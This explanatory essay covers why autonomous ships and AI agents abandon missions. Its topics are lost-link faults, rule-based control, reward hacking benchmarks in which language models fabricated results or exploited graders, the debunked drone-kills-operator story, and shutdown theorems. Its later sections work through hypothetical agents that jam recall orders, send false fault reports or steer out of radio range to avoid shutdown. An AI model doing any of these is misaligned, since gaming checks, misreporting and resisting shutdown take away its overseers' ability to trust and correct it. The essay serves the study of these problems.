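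The boat in the July collision failed to turn away from the Corsair, which was in plain view, whereas the boat in June had apparently tried to get away from an object it could not escape. A fault at several points in the control loop could have caused the July failure. The boat may not have detected the Corsair, or its software may have given avoidance too little weight. A person may also have been steering it, since GARCs can run under remote control and neither report specifies the mode. The person with direct knowledge of the June accident attributed the July collision to the same mixture of software failures and human error. The Pentagon unit that had acquired the technology for the tests then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to two of Reuters' sources.

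Engineers have a firmer explanation for an older case. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a 3,150-pound uncrewed helicopter, at Patuxent River in Maryland. It was supposed to fly a set route over a nearby airfield, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. About 75 minutes after takeoff, the operators lost contact. A program should then have flown the aircraft straight back and landed it, a Navy spokesman explained in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. Instead, it flew 23 miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station, about 30 minutes after losing contact, according to IEEE Spectrum.

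The Navy told FlightGlobal (2010) that a "software anomaly" had allowed the helicopter not to follow its preprogrammed procedures. It restricted Fire Scout flights and developed a software change to correct the fault. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that the error had combined with a user's unfortunate action.

The Fire Scout's lost-link routine did not work as written, unlike the one on the ship that left its station when an antenna broke ashore. The two incidents would look much the same to operators at first, because in both the link goes dead and the machine heads somewhere they never sent it. They would need the software and its logs to tell whether the routine had worked as written.

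### Flight without a motive

People readily assume a motive for such movements. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) attributes the flight to a flaw in the software's logic. Its joking headline works because a machine that flies off looks like one that is escaping.

The evidence against a motive is strongest for the Fire Scout, because the Navy found a software fault and developed a fix. It is weaker for the GARC in June, where the fullest explanation comes from a journalist's account of an investigation and the turn back towards the towboat has no agreed cause, but a gap in the explanation is not evidence of a motive. Given what is known about the accident, an unnoticed object or a tug from the towline is a far more likely cause than a wish to harm the captain.

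When the other vessel is 140 metres from the invented warship, leaving scores 120 and staying scores 100, and those two numbers fully account for the departure. The avoidance score could be described as a simple motive, a desire not to be hit, but that is different from a desire to leave the mission, and the ship's behaviour would show the difference. If the other vessel withdraws to 160 metres, staying scores higher again. A sailor who wanted to desert would keep looking for a chance after the danger had passed, but nothing in this ship's software favours leaving once the sea is clear.

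## Why written rules do not settle every case

The invented warship's designers could set a limit with a rule, such as "do not go more than two miles from the ordered position without permission", rather than letting a sum of weighted scores determine whether the ship leaves. The software would check the rule throughout the voyage.

There is a strong case for giving an autonomous warship written rules. An officer who can't program can read a rule and object to it before the ship sails. Testers can put the ship in a situation the rule covers and see whether it complies. Nobody writes the limits that a trained model learns from examples, but somebody has to write and approve a written rule, so if the ship does harm by following it, an investigator knows whom to ask.

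### A mission written as goals and constraints

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have worked on controlling uncrewed vessels this way since the 1990s. In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) argue that a robot can behave ethically without human-like judgment. Military units already follow rules of engagement under loose supervision, they say, and an uncrewed vessel can do the same if its orders are precise enough. They contrast this approach with the roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposal for armed machines that reason about morality and have something like guilt.

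Their software divides the work as a naval crew does. The lowest layer moves the rudder and engine, like enlisted sailors. The middle layer carries out tasks such as searching an area, like the officers on watch. The top layer has the commanding officer's job of choosing the next goal, but it handles no positions or speeds. It receives a report that the current goal has succeeded or failed, and looks up what comes next. Their sample mission for an underwater vehicle has five goals:

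| Goal | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | Go to 2 | Go to 3 |
| 2. Take a sample in area A | Go to 3 | Go to 5 |
| 3. Search area B | Go to 4 | Go to 4 |
| 4. Meet another vehicle in area C | Go to 5 | Go to 5 |
| 5. Travel to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission aborted |

This mission can unfold in only 18 ways, which can be counted by working back from the last goal. Goal 5 can end in 2 ways. Goal 4 has two outcomes that both lead to goal 5, so there are 4 sequences from there, and goal 3 doubles that to 8. From goal 2 there are 8 sequences after a success and 2 after a failure, or 10 in total. From goal 1 there are 10 after a success and 8 after a failure, which gives 18. A person can type in the outcomes and watch how the program responds to every sequence. Brutzman and colleagues argue that a senior mission specialist can then approve the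 orders and reasonably accept legal responsibility for errors in them.

Run-time ethics checking adds conditions that must hold before a goal starts and while it continues, such as staying outside a hazardous area. These are called ethical constraints, though many are ordinary safety rules. Each condition needs a yes-or-no answer, which can come from a supervising person, a simulation or the vessel's sensors. In one test, the tester answered that area A could not be searched ethically, so the program dropped that goal and moved on to area B. The tester gave the same answer for area B, and the program aborted the mission.

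The 2013 design treated a violated constraint as a failed goal. The group later made a violation a third outcome, so the orders could specify a different response to it. If a violation at any of the first four goals sent the vehicle to the recovery position, and a violation on the way there aborted the mission, the sample mission would have 51 possible sequences, still few enough for a person to try them all.

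### Finding contradictions before sailing

The group also built a Mission Execution Ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things, such as missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, and the relations allowed between them. A program can draw conclusions from these definitions. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) lists rules, for example that a mission must start with exactly one goal and must include that goal.

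Suppose an officer writing orders for a patrol ship mistakenly marks both "patrol" and "refuel" as the starting goal. Only one starting goal is allowed, so a program called a reasoner infers that "patrol" and "refuel" are two names for the same goal. If the orders also state that they are different goals, the reasoner detects a contradiction, and the officer can correct the orders in port. Other automatic checks can find goals the ship could never reach, or loops that would keep it repeating the same goals forever.

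Under two of the most useful rules, a vehicle should not receive a mission unless it can achieve every goal in it and detect every violation of its constraints. Brutzman marks both rules as impossible to express in the ontology's logic. An ordinary program could still check them by comparing what the mission needs with what the vehicle can do, but the ontology alone can't certify a mission.

Orders can conflict in practice even when the written rules contain no formal contradiction. For example, a ship cannot refuel from a tanker if it must also stay 1,000 metres from all vessels. This conflict would not show up in the mission rules Brutzman lists, because they relate goals, constraints and vehicles by name and do not compare distances. Someone would have to encode the length of the fuel hose or notice the problem in a simulation.

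*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes a method that starts with writing the orders in the ontology, then checks their logic, and ends with simulation. The paper applies the method to four naval scenarios, from recovering a sailor overboard to defending a merchant ship against pirates. *Sailor Overboard, 8 Phases* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) contains the mission diagram for the sailor's recovery, in which a vehicle goes to the sailor's best known position and searches if the sailor isn't there. If an unexpected problem occurs, the vehicle halts and awaits further orders.

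The 2020 report, which the arms manufacturer Raytheon funded, concludes that people can keep control of uncrewed systems over long distances and times, even when an enemy interferes, but the evidence does not fully support this. The group had run the eight-phase rescue as a simulation, with a person supplying the responses. Its two earlier underwater vehicles, Phoenix and Aries, had carried out missions in the ocean, but without ethical constraints in their software. The work shows that people can write such orders clearly and test their logic, but not yet that a vessel at sea can reliably judge whether it is about to violate a constraint.

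### When two rules balance

In Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" (1942), a robot gets stuck between two rules. Asimov's robots follow three laws: they must not harm people or let them come to harm, they must obey orders unless that would break the first law, and they must protect themselves unless that would break either of the first two. Two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. When it fails to return, they find it circling the pool.

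Speedy's order was given casually, so it has little force, and his makers strengthened the law of self-protection because he was expensive. The order sends him toward the pool, but the danger there drives him back when he gets close, so he circles at the distance where the two balance. He stops only when one of the men deliberately puts himself in danger, because the first law overrides both the order and self-protection.

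Speedy circles because the laws have strengths as well as ranks, much like the weights in the IvP Helm. If only rank mattered, Speedy would have gone in, since the second law outranks the third. Suppose a warship has an order to inspect a burning tanker. The order pulls the ship closer with a constant force of 40 points, and the danger pushes it away with a force of 8,000 divided by the distance in metres. The push is 20 at 400 metres, so the ship approaches, and 80 at 100 metres, so it retreats. At 200 metres the two forces are equal, and the ship stays there or drifts around the tanker without inspecting it.

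Engineers can break a deadlock like this with a time limit. In the Naval Postgraduate School's design, a task that runs too long counts as a failed goal, and the orders must specify what happens next. Under that rule, Speedy would have returned without the selenium. Strict priorities would also end the circling, but they can do so by sending the ship into danger.

Neither remedy helps unless someone has chosen the right response for the conflict, and conflicts are hard to find by reading a list of rules. Forty rules make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and checking only the pairs can miss conflicts. Suppose a ship must stay within two miles of a point, keep at least one mile from a certain vessel, and avoid shallow water. If that vessel anchors at the point, and the water between one and two miles from it is all shallow, the ship can obey any two of these rules but not all three. The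 conflict depends on where the other vessel anchors, just as the GARC's 80-metre rule became impossible to follow only when the boat was on a short towline.

### Rules that call for judgment

Some rules leave part of the decision to whoever applies them. The clearest example at sea is Rule 2 of the COLREGs. Under this rule, a crew that follows the other rules is still at fault if it neglects a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by the special circumstances of the case. Special circumstances may also make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

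If a cargo ship approaches a warship from the left on a crossing course, the cargo ship must keep clear and the warship must hold its course and speed. If the cargo ship does not turn, Rule 17 of the international collision regulations says the warship may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the other ship isn't taking appropriate action, and must do so once the cargo ship can no longer prevent a collision by itself. In deciding what to do, an experienced officer would consider the size of the ships, the visibility, the room to turn and whether anyone seems to be on watch on the other bridge.

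A programmer has to turn "apparent" into something the software can calculate. If the ships are closing at 20 knots and the software waits until they are half a nautical mile apart, they have 90 seconds, which may be too late for large ships. If it acts at two miles, they have six minutes, but the warship may turn when it should have held its course, just as the cargo ship begins its own turn. No single distance works in every case. More detailed conditions would help, but each covers only circumstances the programmer thought of.

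Brutzman and colleagues left aligning their constraints with the rules of the road for later. Rule 2 is difficult to align because their constraints require yes-or-no answers. Their fallback for doubtful cases is to abandon the mission or refer the decision to a commander. In their example, an enemy submarine escapes into a protected marine reserve, and a vessel following it would need to know whether it may enter. This fallback can work underwater, where they say there are few civilians to endanger and where the boundary of a reserve is on the chart. It works less well on the surface when only 90 seconds remain and the radio link is dead.

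Human officers misjudge these situations too, and a court may decide only afterwards what good seamanship required, so it would be unfair to demand that software get every case right. Engineers could train a model on encounters that experienced officers had judged, which might capture considerations nobody managed to write down. But the officer approving the mission could then no longer read the rule the software follows, and the main reason for having a rule was that the officer could read it.

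Rule 2 also affects what counts as defiance. A ship that turns when an ordinary steering rule requires it to hold its course may be complying with the COLREGs as a whole. An observer could not tell from its track alone whether its software had failed or had departed from that rule in a way the COLREGs permit.

The same problem makes compliance hard to measure. A tester can simulate many encounters and score whether the right ship gave way, how early it turned and how far apart the ships passed. If software failed 1% of the time, its chance of passing all 300 randomly drawn encounters in a test would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Passing them all is therefore fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1% in encounters of that kind. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Neither figure applies to unusual encounters that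 the simulator never produces, which are often the ones where Rule 2 matters. Examiners may also disagree about whether a departure from the rules was justified. A claim like Leidos's, that Seahawk's software applies the COLREGs, is hard to evaluate without knowing the test encounters and scoring criteria.

### A correct rule and a wrong reading

Even when a rule is precise, the ship applies it to what its sensors report, which can be wrong. In one of the 2020 scenarios, an adversary arranges for a hospital ship to emit the electronic signals of a warship. A swarm of robots reacts to the signals and immediately attacks the hospital ship, which Brutzman and colleagues describe as a war crime. The rule to counterattack a hostile warship may be sound, but the robots apply it to the wrong ship.

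In the safer version of the scenario, the robots first compare the signals with other information about the ship, and a person must confirm its identity before they use lethal force. The robots do not attack, and they report the threat and look for whoever is behind it. Waiting for confirmation is a good solution for decisions to fire, where a delay is usually safer than a mistake, but a less complete one for steering, because a ship keeps moving or drifting while it waits.

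Suppose a patrol ship has a rule to withdraw if a hostile vessel comes within five miles. Over several months, 1,000 vessels come that close, 10 of them hostile. The ship's recognition model correctly identifies 90% of the hostile vessels and mistakes 2% of the others for hostile ones. The ship therefore withdraws from 9 hostile vessels and about 20 harmless ones. It has followed its rule every time, but about two-thirds of its withdrawals were unnecessary.

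A second sensor can greatly reduce false withdrawals. Suppose the ship withdraws only if radar and camera both indicate a hostile vessel, and each has the error rates above. If their errors are independent, both will misidentify a harmless vessel only 0.04% of the time, which means fewer than one false withdrawal over the whole period. However, the ship will also recognise only about 8 of the 10 hostile vessels. Fog or a decoy can also fool both sensors at once, and the calculation then no longer holds.

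These recognition systems are often trained models. Brutzman considers machine learning unsuitable for following rules of engagement, but accepts that it can help classify vessels if people apply it carefully. An officer can therefore have read and approved every line of a mission's rules, even though the facts that trigger them come from a model that nobody can read line by line.

### What no program can check for every program

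No checking program can correctly determine, for every possible piece of autonomy software, whether it would ever order the ship off its station. This follows from a theorem that the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it concerns what programs do rather than how their text is written. Rice proved that no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

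The proof builds on Turing's earlier result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. Suppose such a stop-checker existed. Someone could then write a contrary program that takes a program's text and uses the stop-checker to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If so, the contrary program runs forever. Otherwise, it stops. Given its own text, the contrary program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible, so the stop-checker can't exist.

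Now suppose there were a perfect departure-checker for ships. Take any program P, and write a new ship program with two steps:

1. Run P, without letting it send commands to the ship.
2. When P has finished, order the ship to leave its station.

This ship leaves if and only if P stops, so the departure-checker would also determine whether P stops. Since P could be any program, the departure-checker would work as a stop-checker, which Turing had shown to be impossible. The same construction works for other properties if a suitable program replaces the second step.

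Engineers can still verify the program on an autonomous ship. The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about all possible programs, but engineers need to check only their own ship's program, and they can write it so that it is easy to check. They can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and reject any program for which it does. A lost-link routine with 4 modes, a 60-minute counter and a link that is either up or down has 4 × 60 × 2 = 480 possible states. A computer can examine all of them, and every step between them, in far less than a second.

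According to Brutzman and colleagues, the Naval Postgraduate School's Phoenix underwater vehicle planned its missions with a general form of logical reasoning, and there was no general way to prove such a mission correct. For Aries, the group restricted the mission logic, which is the top layer of the software, to a finite set of states and checked every possible outcome. The layers below are still hard to check, because a search routine may loop many times and depend on the shape of the seabed. But if a time limit turns any overrun into a failed goal, the top layer at least has an approved response.

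Digital computers have finite memory, so their programs have a finite number of states. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, too many to examine individually. Engineers have to prove things about whole groups of states at once. How hard this is depends on how the program is written, and it can be very hard for a large trained model.

A successful proof also covers only the question that someone asked. The vessel described earlier left its station because an antenna broke ashore. A check of all 480 states would have shown that an hour of silence always sends the ship to the rendezvous, which would have pleased its designers. To find the mistake, they would have had to ask what could cause the silence besides a failed radio aboard.

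## When leaving the mission earns the higher score

A program can pass every check of its code and still abandon its task, because the score it maximises may reward something else. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, in which an agent learned by trial and error to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Human players try to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race, so they trained the agent on the score.

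The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, timing its turns to hit each one as it returned, and never needed to finish the race. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The agent did what its objective rewarded, and the mistake was assuming that the points measured racing.

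Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind (2020), explains the case as a failure of reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards along the way so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which behaviour scores best unless designers derive them from a "potential", a number assigned to each position. In the simplest version, the agent gains points by moving to a position with a higher number and loses the same points by moving back. If the number were the percentage of the course completed, a boat circling a lagoon would lose on one half of the circle the points it gained on the other, so a full lap would earn nothing. In CoastRunners, the boat gained points from the targets on every lap and did not lose them again.

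### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the intended work. The boat agent, which could play only one game, is an early example. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models that can run commands and edit files.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that could be done honestly or by a shortcut. One task was to prepare data, train a small model on it and report how well that model worked. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission and inferred that the script never opened the trained model. It then made up plausible results and handed in an empty file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used exploits in 0% of its runs, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%, the highest. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's design and early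 training but relied much less on rewards afterwards, did so in 0.6%. That points to reward training as a cause, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates in seven newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It planted a shortcut in each of three data-modelling tasks. In one, the agent had to predict a value from 50 measurements, but the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could raise its public score by looking up a user's earlier values, but this was useless for new users. Two judging models classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. A written warning against such shortcuts lowered the average by only 6.2 percentage points. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of that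 drop, and DeepSeek V4 Pro took the shortcuts more often with the warning than without it. In most of the hacked runs, the agent had named the shortcut or questioned the method.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, gives a much lower figure. Its reviewers found exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) across fourteen models. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code.

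These percentages measure different things. Prasad and colleagues put a shortcut in every task and counted solutions that relied on it, while *OWE-Bench* counted deliberate attempts to get points without doing the engineering. The rates also depend heavily on opportunity. When Thaman closed loopholes, for example by moving the grader's files out of the agent's reach, exploits fell by 87.7% and the models completed as many tasks as before.

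Training had taught the boat agent to collect the points it circled for, but the language models had finished training before the tests began and learned about the score from their instructions. Their behaviour therefore shows a tendency to pursue whatever measure a task supplies, and does not require a fixed score stored inside them.

### A patrol and a strike

The same problem can arise on a warship with no loophole in its scoring at all. Suppose a ship's objective gives it 1 point for each day on patrol, and 100 days remain. An order arrives to carry out a strike, which takes one day and is worth 30 points. The ship has a 50% chance of surviving, in which case it patrols for the other 99 days. Its software compares the expected scores, meaning the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

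strike = 30 + 0.5 × 99 = 79.5

avoid the strike = 100

The software therefore keeps the ship away from the target. The objective contains no term for danger or survival, and sinking lowers the expected score only because a sunken ship earns no more patrol points. To the commander, the ship appears to have abandoned its mission in the face of danger.

The designers could reverse the choice by making the strike worth more than 50.5 points, since the chance of later patrols adds 49.5. They could instead subtract more than 20.5 points for avoiding the strike. Other changes would also reverse the choice, including some made for reasons unrelated to strikes.

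| What changes | Strike | Avoid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.5 | 100 | Avoids |
| The strike is worth 51 points | 100.5 | 100 | Strikes |
| Avoiding the strike costs 21 points | 79.5 | 79 | Strikes |
| Only 58 days remain | 58.5 | 58 | Strikes |
| Only the current day counts | 30 | 1 | Strikes |

With fewer than 59 days left, the ship has less future patrol to lose. So a ship that avoids the strike on the first day would carry out an identical order on day 43, with the same code and objective. An officer who saw it avoid the first strike might think it had changed its mind.

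The ship's choice also depends on how much it discounts future points. If points count 99% as much with each day that passes, patrolling is worth 63.4 points and striking 61.2, so the ship stays away. At 98%, patrolling is worth 43.4 and striking 51.2, so it attacks. An officer approving the ship would have little reason to suspect that a difference of one percentage point in this setting decides whether it follows the order.

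In the extreme case, a ship whose score covers only the current day always chooses the strike. It would even carry out a strike worth 2 points that was almost certain to sink it, because a day's patrol earns only 1. In this example, the ship follows the order only because doing so earns more points that day.

The ship can escape the penalty for avoidance by never receiving a strike order. Suppose the penalty is 25 points. Striking scores 79.5 and receiving the order without carrying it out scores 75, but a ship that never receives the order scores 100. If the software can predict where radio reception is poor and when orders are likely, the highest-scoring course leads out of range. A planner without such predictions can't work this out, although a model trained by trial and error might discover it by accident.

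### The drone that attacked its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a now-famous story of this kind at a London conference in May 2023. He described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator sometimes told it not to attack a site, so it didn't get the points. According to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn* (2023), Hamilton said the drone killed the operator because "that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". When its trainers began to subtract points for killing the operator, he said, the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to reach it.

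None of this had happened, even in a simulation. On 2 June the conference's organiser, the Royal Aeronautical Society, added a correction in which Hamilton said he had misspoken. The correction called the story a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military (Tuquero, 2023, *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*). Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place, and Full Fact could not establish where outside the military the story had originated (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

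This thought experiment could still be right about what would happen, but only under particular assumptions about scoring and permission to fire. Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites and the operator forbids attacks on four of them. If the drone attacks the operator or the tower, it does so before any messages arrive.

| Rule | Obey | Kill the operator | Destroy the tower |
|---|---|---|---|
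| 1 point per site; the drone can fire unless told not to | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| The same, minus 20 points for killing the operator | 6 | −10 | 10 |
| 1 point per site; the drone can fire only after approval | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 point per approved site; the drone can fire unless told not to | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Hamilton's story switches from the first rule to the second partway through. It assumes that the operator's silence counts as permission and that the drone earns points for sites the operator never approved. If either assumption is false, the drone needs the operator's approval to score, so it gains nothing from the attack.

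The drone must also be able to discover the plan. A system that learns by trial and error would have to attack the operator by chance during training and then score higher because the vetoes had stopped. That can happen only if the simulator includes the operator as something the drone can hit and stops the vetoes when the operator dies. A system that plans ahead would need to know where its orders come from.

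Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write its policy on autonomous weapons, told DefenseScoop that learning agents often surprise people. He said this happens more often because an agent takes directions literally or finds hacks in the reward, and rarely because it understands its situation and turns on its controller. His example was a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so it could never lose. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, didn't think the events could have happened as Hamilton described them.

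The outcome is plausible, as Hamilton claimed, under the scoring he described, but how likely anyone is to build a weapon that way is a separate question. A designer who had thought about vetoes would probably reward obeying them, but the CoastRunners researchers also thought their score was sensible.

### Why many goals favour staying in operation

The patrol ship avoids sinking although nobody gave it a goal of survival. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this idea, which Omohundro had also discussed in his work on AI drives, as the instrumental convergence thesis. It states that some instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with something else, would help achieve many different final goals in many situations. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why a robot on an errand would need to survive: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

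Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lays out the argument for shutdown in three steps:

1. For many goals and situations, an agent has a better chance of achieving its goal if it preserves itself.
2. Therefore agents with those goals are likely to try to preserve themselves.
3. Therefore they are likely to avoid shutdown.

The first step is hard to dispute for the patrol ship, which earns nothing once its operators switch it off. The second step does not follow for every objective. When the strike is worth 51 points, the same ship accepts a 50% chance of being destroyed, because self-preservation is useful to it only up to a point. The argument is therefore incomplete without an account of how an agent weighs survival against the rest of its objective.

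### Thornley's theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made part of the argument precise in *The shutdown problem* (2024). The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His first theorem concerns an agent whose only options are to leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed.

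Suppose the patrol ship expects to earn 100 more points if it stays in operation and none if its operators shut it down. It estimates a 30% chance of a shutdown. Jamming its own receiver would cut that chance to 10%, and sending a false fault report would raise it to 90%. The ship's expected score is 70 points if it does nothing, 90 if it jams the receiver and 10 if it sends the report, so it jams the receiver. If it instead expected to lose 50 points by staying in operation, the three values would be −35, −45 and −5, and it would send the false report.

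The theorem does not need points. It holds for any agent whose preferences meet six conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's ranking of two prospects does not depend on what else is available |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would do at the next step and judges its present actions by those predictions |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent ranks two histories equally if they differ only in whether it interfered with the button |
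| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | If the agent ranks two prospects equally, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A and a correspondingly lower chance of B |

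The conditions on indifference imply that the ship ranks shutdown after jamming the receiver equally with shutdown after leaving it alone, and likewise for continued operation. It therefore compares the three actions only by how likely they make each outcome. By Better Chances, if the ship prefers to continue, it chooses the action that makes continuing most likely, and if it prefers shutdown, it tries to get the button pressed.

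This leaves open whether an agent will have a preference. A second theorem addresses that by adding Completeness, the condition that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or ranks them equally. Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long run, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Each short outcome can therefore tie with at most one long outcome. Of the 36 pairs of a short and a long outcome, at most 6 can be ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30. An agent that distinguishes good work from bad will therefore often care whether it keeps running.

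The third theorem is about patience, and it explains what was odd about the ship scored only on the current day. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today may also give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown tomorrow. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice to control the shutdown button. An impatient agent avoids this problem, and Thornley considers impatience a promising remedy, though one that makes the agent less useful. The ship scored only on the current day would give up nothing today to stop its operators from switching it off tomorrow, but it would also sink itself for 2 points.

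None of the three results applies to a system that can't affect its own shutdown. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which people can simply turn off. A route planner that chooses courses and speeds is similar, unless one of the courses would take the ship out of radio range and the software can predict that this would prevent a shutdown.

Training an agent to dislike interfering with the button would break the third condition in the table. Thornley doubts this can give enough assurance. A ship punished in training for jamming its receiver might learn to avoid only jamming, and later mislead its operators or set up a decoy button. Its aversion could also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large reward.

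### What the theoretical arguments leave out

Thorstad disputes that these arguments show it would be difficult to build competent agents that accept shutdown when their actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He points out that an agent can have many goals, and that self-preservation may help with one but conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. Predicting that the agent will resist shutdown therefore requires knowing its goals and how much each counts. A catastrophe would also hinder many goals, which gives an agent with such goals a reason to stop before causing one.

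Thorstad replies to the first theorem with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found in the street than leave it, but drops it when told to. Its preference for eating is unconditional, while its preference for dropping the food is conditional on the request. Thorstad argues that Thornley's setting leaves out the request. If people can ask an agent to shut down before it chooses what to do about the button, two things change.

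First, the request is evidence about the risk of continuing. Suppose the patrol ship's objective gives 100 points for continuing but subtracts 1,000 for sinking a civilian vessel. If the ship puts the risk of a sinking at 1%, continuing is worth 100 − 10 = 90 points. An urgent recall raises that estimate to 20%, which makes continuing worth 100 − 200 = −100 points. Stopping is worth 0, so the ship stops, and it still meets all six of Thornley's conditions.

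Second, an agent may care about the request itself. Such an agent prefers a history in which it complies with an order to stop over one in which it jams its receiver after the order, even if everything else is the same. This preference violates the third condition, so the theorem no longer applies. Thornley's worry about training this aversion remains, but Thorstad replies that trainers would need to instil it deliberately only if the agent were otherwise inclined to ignore people. An agent that doesn't always do what people want can still care enough about them not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

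Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by the AI researchers Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any objective that fits its training, which makes objectives that favour shutdown rare in new situations. Thorstad finds this assumption implausible, since a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. He thinks the experiments on shutdown with language models are too limited to supply the missing support.

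How far this helps with a warship depends on how the ship works. If it runs on a general-purpose model that has learned a great deal about what people want, total indifference to a recall order is a strong assumption, and Thorstad is right to ask for a defence of it. The assumption holds for the original patrol ship, because its objective counts only days on patrol. A recall order matters to that ship's score only as a sign that someone may soon switch it off. A navy would also be concerned about outcomes far less severe than human extinction, because a ship that jams even one recall order is a serious problem.

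Thorstad's last point is that remedies have a price, which he calls a safety tax. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between histories of different lengths. They measured this with a quantity called neutrality:

neutrality = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability that the agent's behaviour leads to a history of a given length, and the sum runs over all possible lengths. With two possible lengths, neutrality is highest, at 1, when both are equally likely. It drops to about 0.47 if the agent chooses the longer one 90% of the time. The agents came close to the maximum and still collected nearly as many coins as they could in whatever time they had.

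A neutral ship scores lower on average than an ordinary one when a longer run would be better for everyone. Suppose the patrol ship can stay out for 50 days, or for 100 if it stops to refuel. An ordinary ship refuels and earns 100 points. A fully neutral ship refuels half the time and earns 75 on average. If refuelling allowed 1,000 days of patrol, the ordinary ship would earn 1,000 and the neutral ship would average 525. Thorstad notes that the gap can grow without limit. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one, since theirs compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length.

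A navy wants its ship to refuel but not to jam a recall order, yet both actions keep the ship in operation longer. Training that removes the ship's reason to jam the order also removes its reason to refuel, unless the designers can get it to treat the two differently.

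## What trained AI models do when told to stop or stay within bounds

Thornley's theorems derive an agent's behaviour from its preferences. Researchers have to infer a trained model's preferences from its behaviour, because nobody can look up a preference about shutdown among the billions of numbers that make up the model. They put the model in a situation where stopping would interrupt its work, repeat the test many times, and count how often it stops.

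Most of these experiments use language models that can run commands on a computer. Training first adjusts the numbers inside such a model until it predicts well how a text continues. Developers then adjust them again using examples of helpful answers, so that the model tends to carry out requests. Many add a third stage, in which the model attempts mathematics and programming problems and receives a reward for each answer that a checker marks correct.

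No stage of training adds a line of code that makes the model stop when told to. The trainers may include examples of stopping, but rewards for other things change the same numbers. For example, if a model in training finds that a file it needs is off limits, it can report the problem or look for another way to finish. If the checker looks only at the final answer, the model gets nothing for reporting the problem but gets a point whenever it finds another way to finish. After thousands of such problems, the model is more likely to keep going when something blocks its task, although no trainer decided that it should. Palisade Research, an American group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, suspects that this kind of training explains the results of its shutdown tests, according to Emarat Al Youm's *ChatGPT Rebels Against Its Operators and Refuses to Switch Itself Off* (2026).

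### An order is one influence among several

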